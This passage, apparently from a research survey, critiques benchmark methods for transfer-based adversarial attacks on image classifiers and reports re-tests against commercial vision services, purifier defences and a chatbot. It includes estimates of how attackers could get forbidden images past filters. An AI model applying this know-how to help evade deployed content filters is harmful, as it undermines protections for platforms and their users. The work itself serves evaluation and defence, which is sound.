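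For TAIG, there is also a mathematical reason to expect this. On a straight path from a black image to the photograph $x$, the integrated gradient of a score $F$ is

$$x \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\eta x)\, d\eta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\eta x$ is a darkened copy of the photograph. Pixel values on the 0–255 scale are never negative, so multiplying by $x$ cannot reverse a sign. An attack that uses only the sign therefore moves every non-black value exactly as it would if it averaged gradients over darkened copies. Other paths break this equality, but they still average over several altered images.

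Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons between input augmentations. With Inception v3 as the substitute and ResNet-50 as the target, VT with 20 copies succeeded 68.62% of the time and DI with one copy succeeded 65.38% of the time. When DI also received 20 copies, its success rate rose to 76.46%, which put VT 7.8 points behind instead of 3.2 points ahead.

The baseline should use its extra computation in a way that helps transfer. Running MI-FGSM for 200 steps would take as much computation as ten-step VT, but the extra steps would probably lower its transfer rate. A much better baseline would use the same 200 evaluations for ten steps with 20 noisy copies each. The most informative baseline for a new attack usually keeps all of the attack's computation and removes only the proposed mechanism.

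A full test of this kind takes a lot of computation. TA-Bench runs 100 steps, so an attack that computes 20 gradients per step needs 2,000 gradient evaluations per photograph. With 5,000 photographs and ten substitute models, the total is 100 million evaluations. A researcher without that much computing time could run the equal-compute check on 1,000 photographs and two substitutes, then use the full set for the main comparison.

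### How the back-end changes a gain

Most papers that propose an attack component test it with I-FGSM or MI-FGSM as the back-end. Li and colleagues tested combinations of input augmentations and momentum methods to find a stronger back-end. Their best combination adds random noise to the image, drops half of the perturbation's patches, resizes the image as DI does, shifts it by up to three pixels, and uses the momentum method PI.

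This back-end lowered the targets' average accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 91.58% under I-FGSM. Both figures are averages over TA-Bench's ten substitutes at a budget of 8. The back-end needed no extra gradient evaluations, since the group made only one altered copy at each step.

The neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) estimates how much each unit in a middle layer contributes to the substitute's output, then alters the image to suppress the important units. Adding NAA to I-FGSM cut the targets' average accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%, the best result of any gradient-computation attack in the comparison. Adding it to the stronger back-end made the attack slightly weaker, with accuracy at 42.60% compared with 42.42% without NAA. At a budget of 16, NAA again helped I-FGSM, lowering accuracy from 83.71% to 44.67%, but not the stronger back-end, which gave 22.93% with NAA and 22.73% without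 it.

The 19-point gain over I-FGSM is real, but an attacker can get the same benefit and much more from random changes to the input. Perhaps both methods stop the attack from relying on details peculiar to the substitute, so using one leaves little for the other to correct. Results for individual substitutes also differ from the average. With the strong back-end, NAA lowered accuracy by about four points with Inception v3 and five with MLP-Mixer, but raised it by more than two with ResNet-50.

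A weak back-end can also hide a useful attack. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under each back-end, before and after adding the attack. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Added attack | Substitute | I-FGSM alone | I-FGSM with the attack | Strong back-end alone | Strong back-end with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAA | Mean of ten | 91.58% | 72.65% | 42.42% | 42.60% |
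| ILA++ | Mean of ten | 91.58% | 79.85% | 42.42% | 41.50% |
| FIA | Mean of ten | 91.58% | 80.07% | 42.42% | 54.14% |
| SGM | Swin-B | 94.81% | 90.55% | 45.24% | 24.27% |
| SE | DeiT-B | 90.28% | 89.18% | 36.58% | 18.61% |
| LinBP | ConvNeXt-B | 88.32% | 89.05% | 33.64% | 18.81% |

FIA gains more than 11 points with I-FGSM but loses nearly 12 with the strong back-end. LinBP on ConvNeXt-B looks slightly harmful with I-FGSM, but with the strong back-end it is one of the two best attacks in the comparison. A researcher who tested LinBP only with I-FGSM might have abandoned it.

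The ranking of methods that retrain the substitute also changes. DRA fine-tunes the substitute so that attacks push images further from the normal distribution of their class. All results below start from ResNet-50, again with a budget of 8.

| Substitute | I-FGSM | Strong back-end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% |
| Bayesian substitute | 63.40% | 27.09% |
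| LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% |

RFA and DRA lead by a wide margin when used with I-FGSM. With the strong back-end, both do worse than no retraining, while the Bayesian method and LGV still help. DRA even does slightly worse with the strong back-end than with I-FGSM.

The best settings can also change with the back-end. When tuning ILA, an earlier intermediate-level attack, on ResNet-50, the group selected the second stage with I-FGSM and the fourth with the strong back-end. On ViT-B, they selected layer 4 with I-FGSM and layer 12 with the strong back-end. Anyone who changes the back-end but keeps the old layer may therefore be testing a badly configured attack.

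Making the back-end more elaborate does not always help either. Adding SI to I-FGSM lowered the targets' accuracy from 91.58% to 88.26%, but adding it to the strong back-end made the average result nearly a point worse, and adding Admix made it worse still. The group suspects that combining so many augmentations distorts the image too much. It also left every augmentation at its default strength, so a milder version of SI might have helped. With EfficientNetV2-M as the substitute, adding SI lowered the targets' accuracy from 52.98% to 44.00%, so no single combination is strongest for every network.

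A paper should therefore report results for a new attack with both a simple back-end, to show what the attack does by itself and allow comparison with older papers, and a strong one, to show whether it adds anything to existing techniques. Attacks that train a generator are an exception, because they don't compute gradients for each photograph and cannot use an iterative back-end. TA-Bench instead compares them with the strong back-end used as a complete attack, which beat all of them on average.

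### What the 2026 review found

Wang and colleagues re-ran attacks from six categories under the same settings to check whether newer attacks beat older ones in the same category. They mostly used ResNet-50 as the surrogate model, and they used MI-FGSM as the back-end unless an attack had its own optimisation procedure.

Several newer attacks did not beat older ones. AI-FGTM replaces the sign function with a smoother one, the hyperbolic tangent, and takes its momentum and step sizes from Adam, a method for training networks. AdaMSI-FGM adapts the momentum and step size during the attack. Both had average attack rates well below that of VMI-FGSM, the earlier combination of variance tuning and MI-FGSM. The review's averages include the substitute model, so the last column gives means recalculated over the twelve unseen models.

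| Attack | Published mean | Mean over unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| AI-FGTM | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | 39.9% | 34.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 48.8% |

(NI-FGSM is MI-FGSM with the gradient computed at the point where the accumulated momentum would take the image.)

Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that the review lists after VMI-FGSM, ten have a lower average than VMI-FGSM. The group takes this as evidence that the original papers made unfair comparisons. But its own comparison is unfair in the computation it allows, because it equalises the number of steps but not the number of gradients. AI-FGTM needs one gradient per step, so VMI-FGSM gets about twenty times as much computation.

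MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison for AI-FGTM than VMI-FGSM is, since it also uses one gradient per step. AI-FGTM trails MI-FGSM by about two points, compared with sixteen for VMI-FGSM. It had the lower rate on all thirteen models, but some of the differences were only 0.1 points, and the results aren't independent because the models all received versions of the same photographs. AdaMSI-FGM, which also appears to need only one gradient per step, beat MI-FGSM by 1.6 points and was level with NI-FGSM. On this evidence, neither AI-FGTM nor AdaMSI-FGM clearly improves transfer, but both are much closer to comparable attacks than the comparison with VMI-FGSM suggests.

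Another possible advantage of AI-FGTM, which the review did not measure, is that it changes the image less than MI-FGSM does at the same budget. The hyperbolic tangent can return any value between −1 and 1, so a pixel with a weak or inconsistent gradient need not move by a full step. If so, a fair test would compare the two attacks at equal visibility, for instance by raising AI-FGTM's budget until both attacks' images are equally similar to the originals on a chosen measure.

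In the review, DEM is close to an equal-compute baseline for input transformations. It averages gradients over several copies of the image, each resized and padded as in DI but by different amounts. Its average attack rate was 68.1%, compared with 49.6% for ordinary DI. Of the 15 input transformations listed after DEM, seven did worse, one did equally well and seven did better. The best was OPS at 91.2%, but the review does not report how many gradient evaluations each attack used, though it recommends that future papers do so.

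### Zhao's comparison within categories

Zhao and colleagues controlled computation more strictly. They implemented only the central technique of each attack, without the extras that the original version included by default, and gave attacks in the same category the same key settings. They ran all five input augmentations for 50 steps with five copies per step. The table gives the augmentations' success rates with ResNet-50 as the source model and a perturbation budget of 16.

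| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| TI | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| VT | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| SI | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| Admix | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

DI, the oldest of the five attacks, performed best on every target, and Admix, the most recent, performed worst. VT beat TI on Inception v3 and ViT-B in these results, although the group states that DI and TI always perform best.

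The researchers attribute DI's lead to the greater diversity of its altered copies. They measured diversity by how much each augmentation changed the substitute's highest class score. DI had by far the largest value, at 0.23. TI came next with 0.0017, followed by SI (0.00039) and VT (0.000091), while Admix had a negative value of −0.035. This measure correctly ranks DI first and Admix last, but otherwise fits the success rates poorly. DI's value is over 100 times TI's, although their success rates differ by only two to seven points, and VT beats SI on all four targets despite having a much lower value.

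Among the momentum methods, PI did best on all four targets. MI-FGSM did worst on the three convolutional targets, and NI-FGSM did slightly worse than MI-FGSM on ViT-B. FIA and NAA did best among the attacks that disturb middle-layer features. Among the generators, GAPF did best on the three convolutional targets other than the substitute, and CDA did best on ViT-B.

Attacks within a category share the same settings, but results from different categories are not comparable. The momentum attacks used 10 gradient evaluations per photograph, while the input augmentations used 250. PI's 66.0% on Inception v3 is therefore impressive beside DI's 69.8%, which took 25 times as many gradient evaluations.

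The group also repeated the whole experiment five times on 1,000 photographs. Sixteen of the 23 attacks gave identical results each time, and the other seven had standard deviations between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points. None of the 23 original papers had included statistical analysis. The identical results seem to conflict with the two-point spread that Yang's group found for repeated runs of MI-FGSM, but results may well vary less when a run is repeated on one machine with fixed software than when it is repeated elsewhere.

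### TransferBench and the value of queries

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to attacks outside the usual threat model. These attacks build images on an ensemble of substitutes, then send a few queries to the target and use its answers to refine the images. Their developers credit the refinement with achieving high success rates in very few queries.

The benchmark covers 15 attacks and 11 target models, some of them robust, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some settings use substitute models of similar architecture, and others use a mixture. Brau and colleagues kept query budgets consistent across settings and recorded the success rate and the average number of queries per success. They also ran baselines that do not use the target's outputs to refine the image.

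*TransferBench* reports that the refinement brought little or no benefit and that existing methods failed to generalise to the harder settings. Most of the success apparently came from the substitute models. This resembles the result for VT, where a baseline without the advertised mechanism was enough to explain the attack's performance.

If an attacker may send five versions of an image and needs only one to succeed, the success rate can rise even if the attacker ignores the model's answers. If each version had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed 83% of the time. The real increase would be smaller because versions of the same photograph are far from independent. A baseline that sends the same number of versions without learning from the answers shows how much of the improvement comes from feedback rather than repeated attempts.

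### Tuning without sight of the final targets

Choosing an attack's layer, step size, number of copies or augmentation strength by its success on the final targets uses information that the attacker would not have, as does choosing the number of steps this way.

Suppose a feature attack can disturb layer 2, 3 or 4 of the substitute. These choices succeed 41%, 46% and 44% of the time on a set of development networks, and 38%, 43% and 47% of the time on the final target. An attacker who cannot test on the target would pick layer 3 and succeed 43% of the time. Researchers who choose the layer by testing on the target would report 47%, four points more than that attacker would get.

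Chance adds to this even when the settings are equally good. If ten settings all have a true rate of 50%, and each is measured on a separate sample of 1,000 photographs, the highest measured rate will be about 2.4 points too high on average. Using the same photographs for all ten makes their errors partly correlated, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The more settings a researcher tries for a new attack, the larger its advantage over a rival left at its defaults.

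Both the test photographs and the test networks should therefore be kept out of tuning. Li and colleagues tuned on 500 separate photographs but used the same ten networks for tuning and for their main test, so they repeated the test on 15 other networks, seven convolutional and eight transformers.

The strong back-end left these 15 networks with 52.65% accuracy on average, compared with 42.42% for the original ten. This ten-point difference may come from tuning on the original networks, or the new networks may be harder to fool. Comparing each attack's gain over the back-end from the same substitute removes part of that difference.

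| Attack and substitute | Gain on the original networks | Gain on the 15 others | Attack's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE, DeiT-B | 18.0 points | 12.4 points | From its original paper |
| LinBP, ConvNeXt-B | 14.8 points | 11.7 points | Tuned on the original networks |

Both gains shrank, but SE's shrank more, although the group had not tuned it. SE's drop must therefore have another cause, such as a poorer match between DeiT-B and the new networks, or SE having stood out partly because it was the best of many results. The results on the 15 networks confirm that large gains survive on targets not used for tuning, but we cannot tell from them how much tuning had inflated the original figures. The 15 are also not a fully independent test, because they include larger or newer relatives of the original networks, such as ViT-L, BEiT-L and Swin V2-L.

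The amount of tuning also differed between attacks. The group searched for the best middle layer for ILA, FIA, NAA, LinBP and several others, but left VT, IR, TAIG, SE and a few more at the settings in their original papers. FDA, a feature attack left at its original settings, did worse than plain I-FGSM, leaving target accuracy at 94.72% rather than 91.58%. It may be a weak attack, or its settings may not suit these networks.

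Zhao and colleagues used the transfer results to choose the steps, copies and layers, with no separate set of target networks for tuning. Every attack in a category then received the same settings, so this probably distorts the rankings less than the rates. IAA's results need caution. On DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, it led the methods that modify the substitute, and Zhao and colleagues attribute its success mainly to how it optimises its settings for transfer. Whether that is a fair advantage depends on which networks were used to optimise those settings.

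Targeted attacks make blind tuning harder. A perfect success rate on the substitute is weak evidence of transfer, as with Po+Trip, so the attacker can't just keep the setting that reaches the chosen label most often there. On a very resistant network, every setting may succeed close to 0% of the time, which makes the settings hard to compare. The development networks should therefore include some on which success rates are neither near zero nor near 100%.

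An attacker with several downloaded networks can choose an attack's settings without using the target. With four networks, the attacker can make images on three, test them on the fourth, and repeat this with each network left out in turn. The attacker then picks the setting with the best average result and makes the final images on all four networks. A researcher can follow the same procedure for the new attack and every rival, trying the same number of settings for each and testing on the final targets only once.

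### Where the re-tests disagree

The re-tests use different designs, which the table summarises.

| | Attacks | Control of cost | Back-end | Choice of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | More than 30 | Equal backward passes for VT, IR, TAIG and their baselines | I-FGSM and a strong combination | Partly tuned, on separate photographs |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 | Equal steps, not equal gradients | Mostly MI-FGSM | In the released code |
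| Zhao and colleagues | 23 | Equal steps and copies within a category | Central technique alone | From transfer results |
| Brau and colleagues | 15 | Consistent query budgets | Substitute ensembles | — |

The review and Zhao's study rank Admix and DI differently, probably because the review does not equalise the number of image copies each attack uses. Admix beats DI in the review, 56.6% to 49.6%, but comes well behind it in Zhao's study. The original Admix uses several copies of the image and DI only one. When DI's resizing is applied to several copies, as in DEM, it beats Admix in the review too.

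TI has the lowest average of all the input transformations in the review but is near the top of Zhao's table. The two groups may have run different versions, since the review describes smoothing the gradient as a shortcut for shifting the image, whereas Zhao's group tested TI with several separately transformed copies. Smoothing also seems to work much better against some targets than others. In the review, TI raised MI-FGSM's rate against the DiffPure defense from 13.3% to 32.3% but lowered it on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%.

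The results for feature attacks are further apart. From ResNet-50 to Inception v3 at a budget of 16, FIA scored 40.2% in the review and 88.4% in Zhao's study, and NAA scored 38.2% and 85.0%. Both groups ran MI-FGSM for ten steps, and their scores differed by only about 18 points. The number of steps is a likely cause, because the review gave the feature attacks ten steps, while Zhao's group gave them 50 after finding that ten were too few. In the review, NAA fooled even the substitute model only 84.7% of the time, which also suggests that the attack had not finished or was poorly configured.

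DRA is the clearest case of a ranking that depends on the back-end. It has the highest average of the review's model-related attacks, 86.4% compared with 46.5% for SGM. TA-Bench also finds DRA far stronger when both use I-FGSM at the same budget of 16, with target accuracy falling to 13.43% under DRA and 49.48% under SGM from ResNet-50. With the strong back-end, however, accuracy is 12.57% under SGM and 14.66% under DRA, so DRA barely improves on the 15.30% from an ordinary ResNet-50. DRA helps an attacker who uses a simple procedure but adds almost nothing if the attacker already uses strong augmentation.

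Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that rankings within a category stay largely the same after adding an attack from another category. They combined fewer techniques than TA-Bench's back-end does, which may explain why they saw less change. The two groups also disagree about momentum. PI beat MI-FGSM by ten points on Inception v3 in Zhao's ten-step test, but there was almost no difference between them in TA-Bench after 100 steps at a budget of 8. Nobody has yet separated the effects of the budget and the schedule on this comparison.

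GAPF, called LTP in the review, leads the generators in all three broad re-tests, with the best average among untargeted generators in both TA-Bench and the review and the highest rates on most of Zhao's undefended targets. Consistent results across different photographs, budgets and target lists are better evidence than a first place in any one re-test, although this evidence applies only to generators.

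## What the rates say about systems in use

Tests of altered photographs on commercial image-classification services have produced average or individual attack rates from about 6% to 94%. Much of that range comes from differences in how the studies defined success and which attacks they tried.

### Assumptions that a deployed system may break

In the benchmark, the substitute and the target were trained on the same photographs and the same 1,000 classes. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested transfer between models trained on different datasets. A commercial service probably has private training data and its own, longer list of labels. It also accepts photographs of many sizes and may compress, resize or clean them before classifying them, whereas benchmark images are usually at or near the target's input size.

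A service's output also differs from that of a benchmark target, which returns one label. A service often returns several, each with a confidence score. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) includes a photograph of a baseball that Amazon's service, AWS Rekognition, labelled "sports" (91.7%), "sphere" (86.7%) and "baseball" (78.9%). All three labels are reasonable, but a test that checked only the first label for "baseball" would record an error.

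Most of these differences make the attacker's task harder. But a longer list of labels can raise the measured attack rate, because a small change to the image may be enough to swap one correct label for another.

### Four commercial services in 2022

Mao's group attacked AWS Rekognition, Google Cloud Vision, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. To imitate an attacker with limited resources, they trained or fine-tuned their substitute models on only ten ImageNet classes, with about 500 photographs per class. They combined nine attacks with a range of substitutes in 180 ways and applied each combination to the same 200 photographs. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on the 0–1 scale (25.5/255), well above the customary 16/255. The group acknowledged that some of the noise was visible and called the experiment a stress test.

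The researchers read each service's responses to the original photographs and listed by hand the labels that counted as correct for each class. They ignored labels with a confidence below 50% for Google and AWS, or below 10% for Baidu and Aliyun. They counted an attack as successful if no correct label remained above the threshold. They also measured how often the service reported the same wrong class as the substitute model, which is closer to targeted success.

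The first two columns of figures below are averages over all combinations that used a ResNet substitute. The last column comes from a separate test with random noise.

| Service | No correct label left | Substitute's wrong class reported | No correct label left, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
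| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Aliyun's second figure can exceed its first because a response may contain both a correct label and the wrong one. The first column also includes any photographs the service would have failed on without an attack, which could account for much of the lowest rates.

For the noise test, the group randomly added or subtracted the full 25.5 for every pixel value, and drew new patterns until one fooled the substitute or 1,000 attempts had passed. This method uses no gradients, yet it beat the average attack on every service. It also beat FGSM, one of the two strongest attacks in the main test, whose rate on Google with an ordinary ResNet the group estimated by regression at about 31%. Selecting patterns on the substitute may have helped the noise a little, but much of the success at this budget probably reflects a general sensitivity to noise rather than weaknesses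 that the substitute and the service share.

Across the experiments, the success rate had a correlation of over 0.8 with the perturbation's overall size ($\ell_2$ norm), but at most 0.41 with its largest change to any single pixel value ($\ell_\infty$ norm). This fits the earlier suggestion that momentum helps partly by using more of the perturbation budget.

One ranking from the benchmark did carry over: FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM, as in the early ImageNet tests. The margin was seven points with ResNet substitutes and 15 with VGG substitutes. The study lists I-FGSM as PGD, but the group had removed PGD's random start, which makes the two attacks the same. The study didn't include MI-FGSM or any of the later attacks, so its results don't show whether the benchmark ranks those correctly.

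Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services because the results depend on ten classes and hand-made lists of labels. A second experiment, in which the services classified faces as male or female, supports this warning. Aliyun had the lowest error rate on objects but changed its answer for women's faces most often (8.2%, compared with 2.8% for AWS). In the object test, the service, which an attacker usually can't choose, explained about 65% of the variation in success rates by itself. The choice of attack added another 24 percentage points.

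### Google Cloud Vision and the newer attacks

Zhao and colleagues later tested Google Cloud Vision with their 23 attacks and PGD, at a budget of 16 and mostly with ResNet-50 as the substitute. They sent 100 altered images per attack and counted a success whenever the service's top label differed from the one it gave the original photograph. The table compares the range of rates in each category with the same attacks' rates on Inception v3.

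| Attacks | Inception v3 | Google Cloud Vision |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6% | 55% |
| Momentum methods | 55.8–66.0% | 59–63% |
| Input augmentations | 53.4–69.8% | 61–67% |
| Feature attacks | 43.5–88.4% | 62–74% |
| Changed substitutes | 55.4–89.2% | 60–79% |
| Untargeted generators | 65.1–99.2% | 80–94% |
| TTP, a targeted generator | 89.0% | 67% |

The top of the ranking held on Google's service, where the four untargeted generators took the first four places. GAPF led with 94%, and it also led on Inception v3. The order lower down was much less stable. Admix, the weakest augmentation on both Inception v3 and ViT-B, had the highest rate of the five on Google's service, at 67% compared with 65% for DI. With 100 images per attack, each rate has a sampling margin of about nine points, so the test cannot reliably rank any of the augmentations against each other.

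Over all the published rows, the rank correlation between attack rates on Google's service and on Inception v3 is about 0.59, where 1 would mean an identical order. Between the service and DenseNet-121 it is about 0.41. Benchmark results are therefore some guide to which attacks will work on this service, but an attack's lead of a few points on an ImageNet classifier is very weak evidence that it will do better on the service.

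The rates are not comparable with the earlier study's. PGD succeeded 55% of the time here, but Mao's group reported only about 22% to 24% on Google's service, despite using a larger budget. Different substitutes and changes to the service may explain part of the gap, but the scoring rules alone could produce a large gap. If noise moved "sphere" above "sports" in the baseball example, Zhao's group would count a success, but Mao's group would not as long as "baseball" stayed above the threshold. Sending the same photographs with random noise added, or resaved as JPG files, would have shown how easily the first label changes.

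*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022), which introduced DRA, uses a third rule on the same service, treating labels with similar meanings as the same. It shows images of a hamster and an arctic fox that the service labelled as corn. Both are clear errors under any sensible rule, but two chosen examples cannot show how often such errors occur.

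### Purifiers and other defences

A deployed system may include a purifier, a network meant to remove an adversarial perturbation before classification. NRP is a purifier trained on images altered by feature attacks. DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Other defences change the classifier itself. PubDef trains it to resist transfer attacks, using adversarial examples made with 24 public models.

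The table gives results from Zhao and colleagues at a budget of 16. AT is a classifier adversarially trained at a budget of 8. The first row shows the share of unaltered photographs that each system mislabels.

| Attack | NRP | DiffPure | AT | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.8% | 8.3% | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| PGD | 78.9% | 13.1% | 22.1% | 48.7% |
| PI | 93.3% | 20.4% | 22.8% | 73.1% |
| FIA | 71.6% | 28.5% | 25.1% | 92.6% |
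| RFA | 21.0% | 69.4% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| CDA | 3.9% | 62.0% | 26.0% | 98.1% |
| GAPF | 14.3% | 28.9% | 23.4% | 99.3% |

The two purifiers fail on different attacks. CDA's broad, regular patterns resemble NRP's training examples, so NRP removes them well. DiffPure adds fine-grained random noise, which leaves them largely intact. PGD's perturbations are also fine-grained, and DiffPure removes them well while NRP does not. A company that tested NRP only against generator-based attacks such as CDA, or DiffPure only against PGD, would conclude that its system was nearly safe.

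AT looks much more consistent, but it misclassifies many unaltered photographs. PGD, PI and GAPF add at most 1.2 points to its clean error, but RFA, whose substitute is itself adversarially trained, raises the error to 62.0%. Of the four, PubDef is the most accurate on unaltered photographs, but its developers tested it at a budget of 4, and at 16 the generators fool it almost every time.

NRP's figures for CDA are odd because NRP apparently mislabels fewer attacked photographs than unaltered ones. The purifier may work better on the kind of image it was trained on, or the two figures may have been counted by different rules.

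An attacker who does not know which defence is in place could send two versions of each photograph, one made with PI and one with RFA, and would succeed at least as often as with the better of the two attacks. The success rate would be at least 93.3% against NRP, 69.4% against DiffPure, 62.0% against AT and 73.1% against PubDef. These figures include clean errors, but they show that a low rate for one attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

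A stronger attack of the same general kind can also fool these defences much more often. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, replacing I-FGSM with GRA, a later gradient-based attack, raised the success rate from 8.7% to 41.3% against DiffPure, from 5.9% to 73.6% against HGD, another purifier, and from 42.3% to 75.4% against NRP.

A defence's name does not identify the whole system. MI-FGSM from ResNet-50, with ten steps and a budget of 16, fooled HGD 17.9% of the time in Wang's review and 87.5% in Zhao's study. A likely cause is that the two put different classifiers behind the purifier. The later study also reports that PGD beats three simple defences (reducing the number of colour levels, replacing random pixels, and random resizing and padding) 98% to 100% of the time. Since PGD reached at most 79.6% on undefended networks other than the substitute, these defences were probably protecting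 the substitute itself, ResNet-50. If so, the results show that the defences fail against an attacker who has the classifier, but not how they would affect transfer.

*TransferBench* adds a setting in which the substitutes share a family but the target has been made robust, and it describes attacks on robust models as "still an open problem". Success fell sharply when the substitutes came from a different family than the target. An attacker who knows nothing about a deployed system is closer to this situation than to the usual benchmark. However, these results cover only methods available in 2025, and later methods may succeed more often.

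### When the system answers in words

Vision-language models take an image and reply in free text. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that images made on an ensemble of substitutes also misled Bard, then Google's chatbot. The 2026 paper on closed-source models, discussed earlier, reports an average targeted rate of 85.5%. That is far above most targeted rates on ImageNet classifiers, but it doesn't show that the commercial models are easier to fool.

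A program can check an ImageNet classifier's answer by comparing two labels, but when a model describes an image in words, someone has to decide what counts as wrong. Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs of teapots to look like accordions to a model. The word "teapot" is missing from 50 of the descriptions, so the success rate is 50% if every missing word counts. But 20 of those descriptions say "kettle" or "ceramic pot", which a person might accept, and the rate would then be 30%. Fifteen descriptions mention an accordion, which gives a rate of 15% if any mention of the target counts. Six of those also mention a teapot, and leaving them out lowers the rate to 9%.

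Some tests may score an attack by whether the description resembles that of a second image. This is often an easier goal than one exact label, because two street scenes can have similar descriptions before any attack. Scoring the unaltered photograph against the same goal would measure that overlap. The wording of the question also affects the rate, and a model may describe the same image differently on a second try. Readers therefore need a paper's questions, scoring rule and result without an attack to interpret its rate. Even with that information, the rate should be listed in a separate table from ImageNet rates.

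### A comparison of attacks or an estimate of risk

The benchmark's artificial conditions are useful for comparing attacks. If every attack is tested on the same classifier, photographs and label set, a difference in the rates comes from the attacks and their settings. Testing only on commercial services would remove that control, since a company can change its model between experiments without telling anyone. The generators' lead on Google Cloud Vision is some evidence that large differences in the benchmark can carry over to a system with unknown training data.

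The same rate may overestimate risk because the attacker starts with the target's own training data and labels, and the target usually does nothing to clean the image. It may also underestimate risk because the benchmark gives the attacker one attempt on a photograph that somebody else selected. Mao's group found that photographs the substitute already misclassified made better starting points for an attack. A real attacker can look for such photographs, while the benchmark's filters often remove them.

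The attacker's purpose matters as much as the rate. Suppose an attack gets each forbidden photograph past a filter with an independent probability of 6.4%, the lowest average rate in the 2022 study. An attacker who has 50 such photographs and needs only one to pass would succeed about 96% of the time, but one who needs a particular photograph to pass would succeed 6.4% of the time, and probably less often if the system must also give it a chosen label. These figures don't account for the chance that a person reviews the image or that the service blocks the account after several attempts.

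A company can get a better estimate by attacking its own complete system, including compression and any purifier, with photographs like those its users send. An attack should count as successful if it changes the system's decision, for example from blocking an image to publishing it. The company should also run unaltered photographs and random noise as controls, and try several kinds of attack, including at least one generator and one robust substitute.
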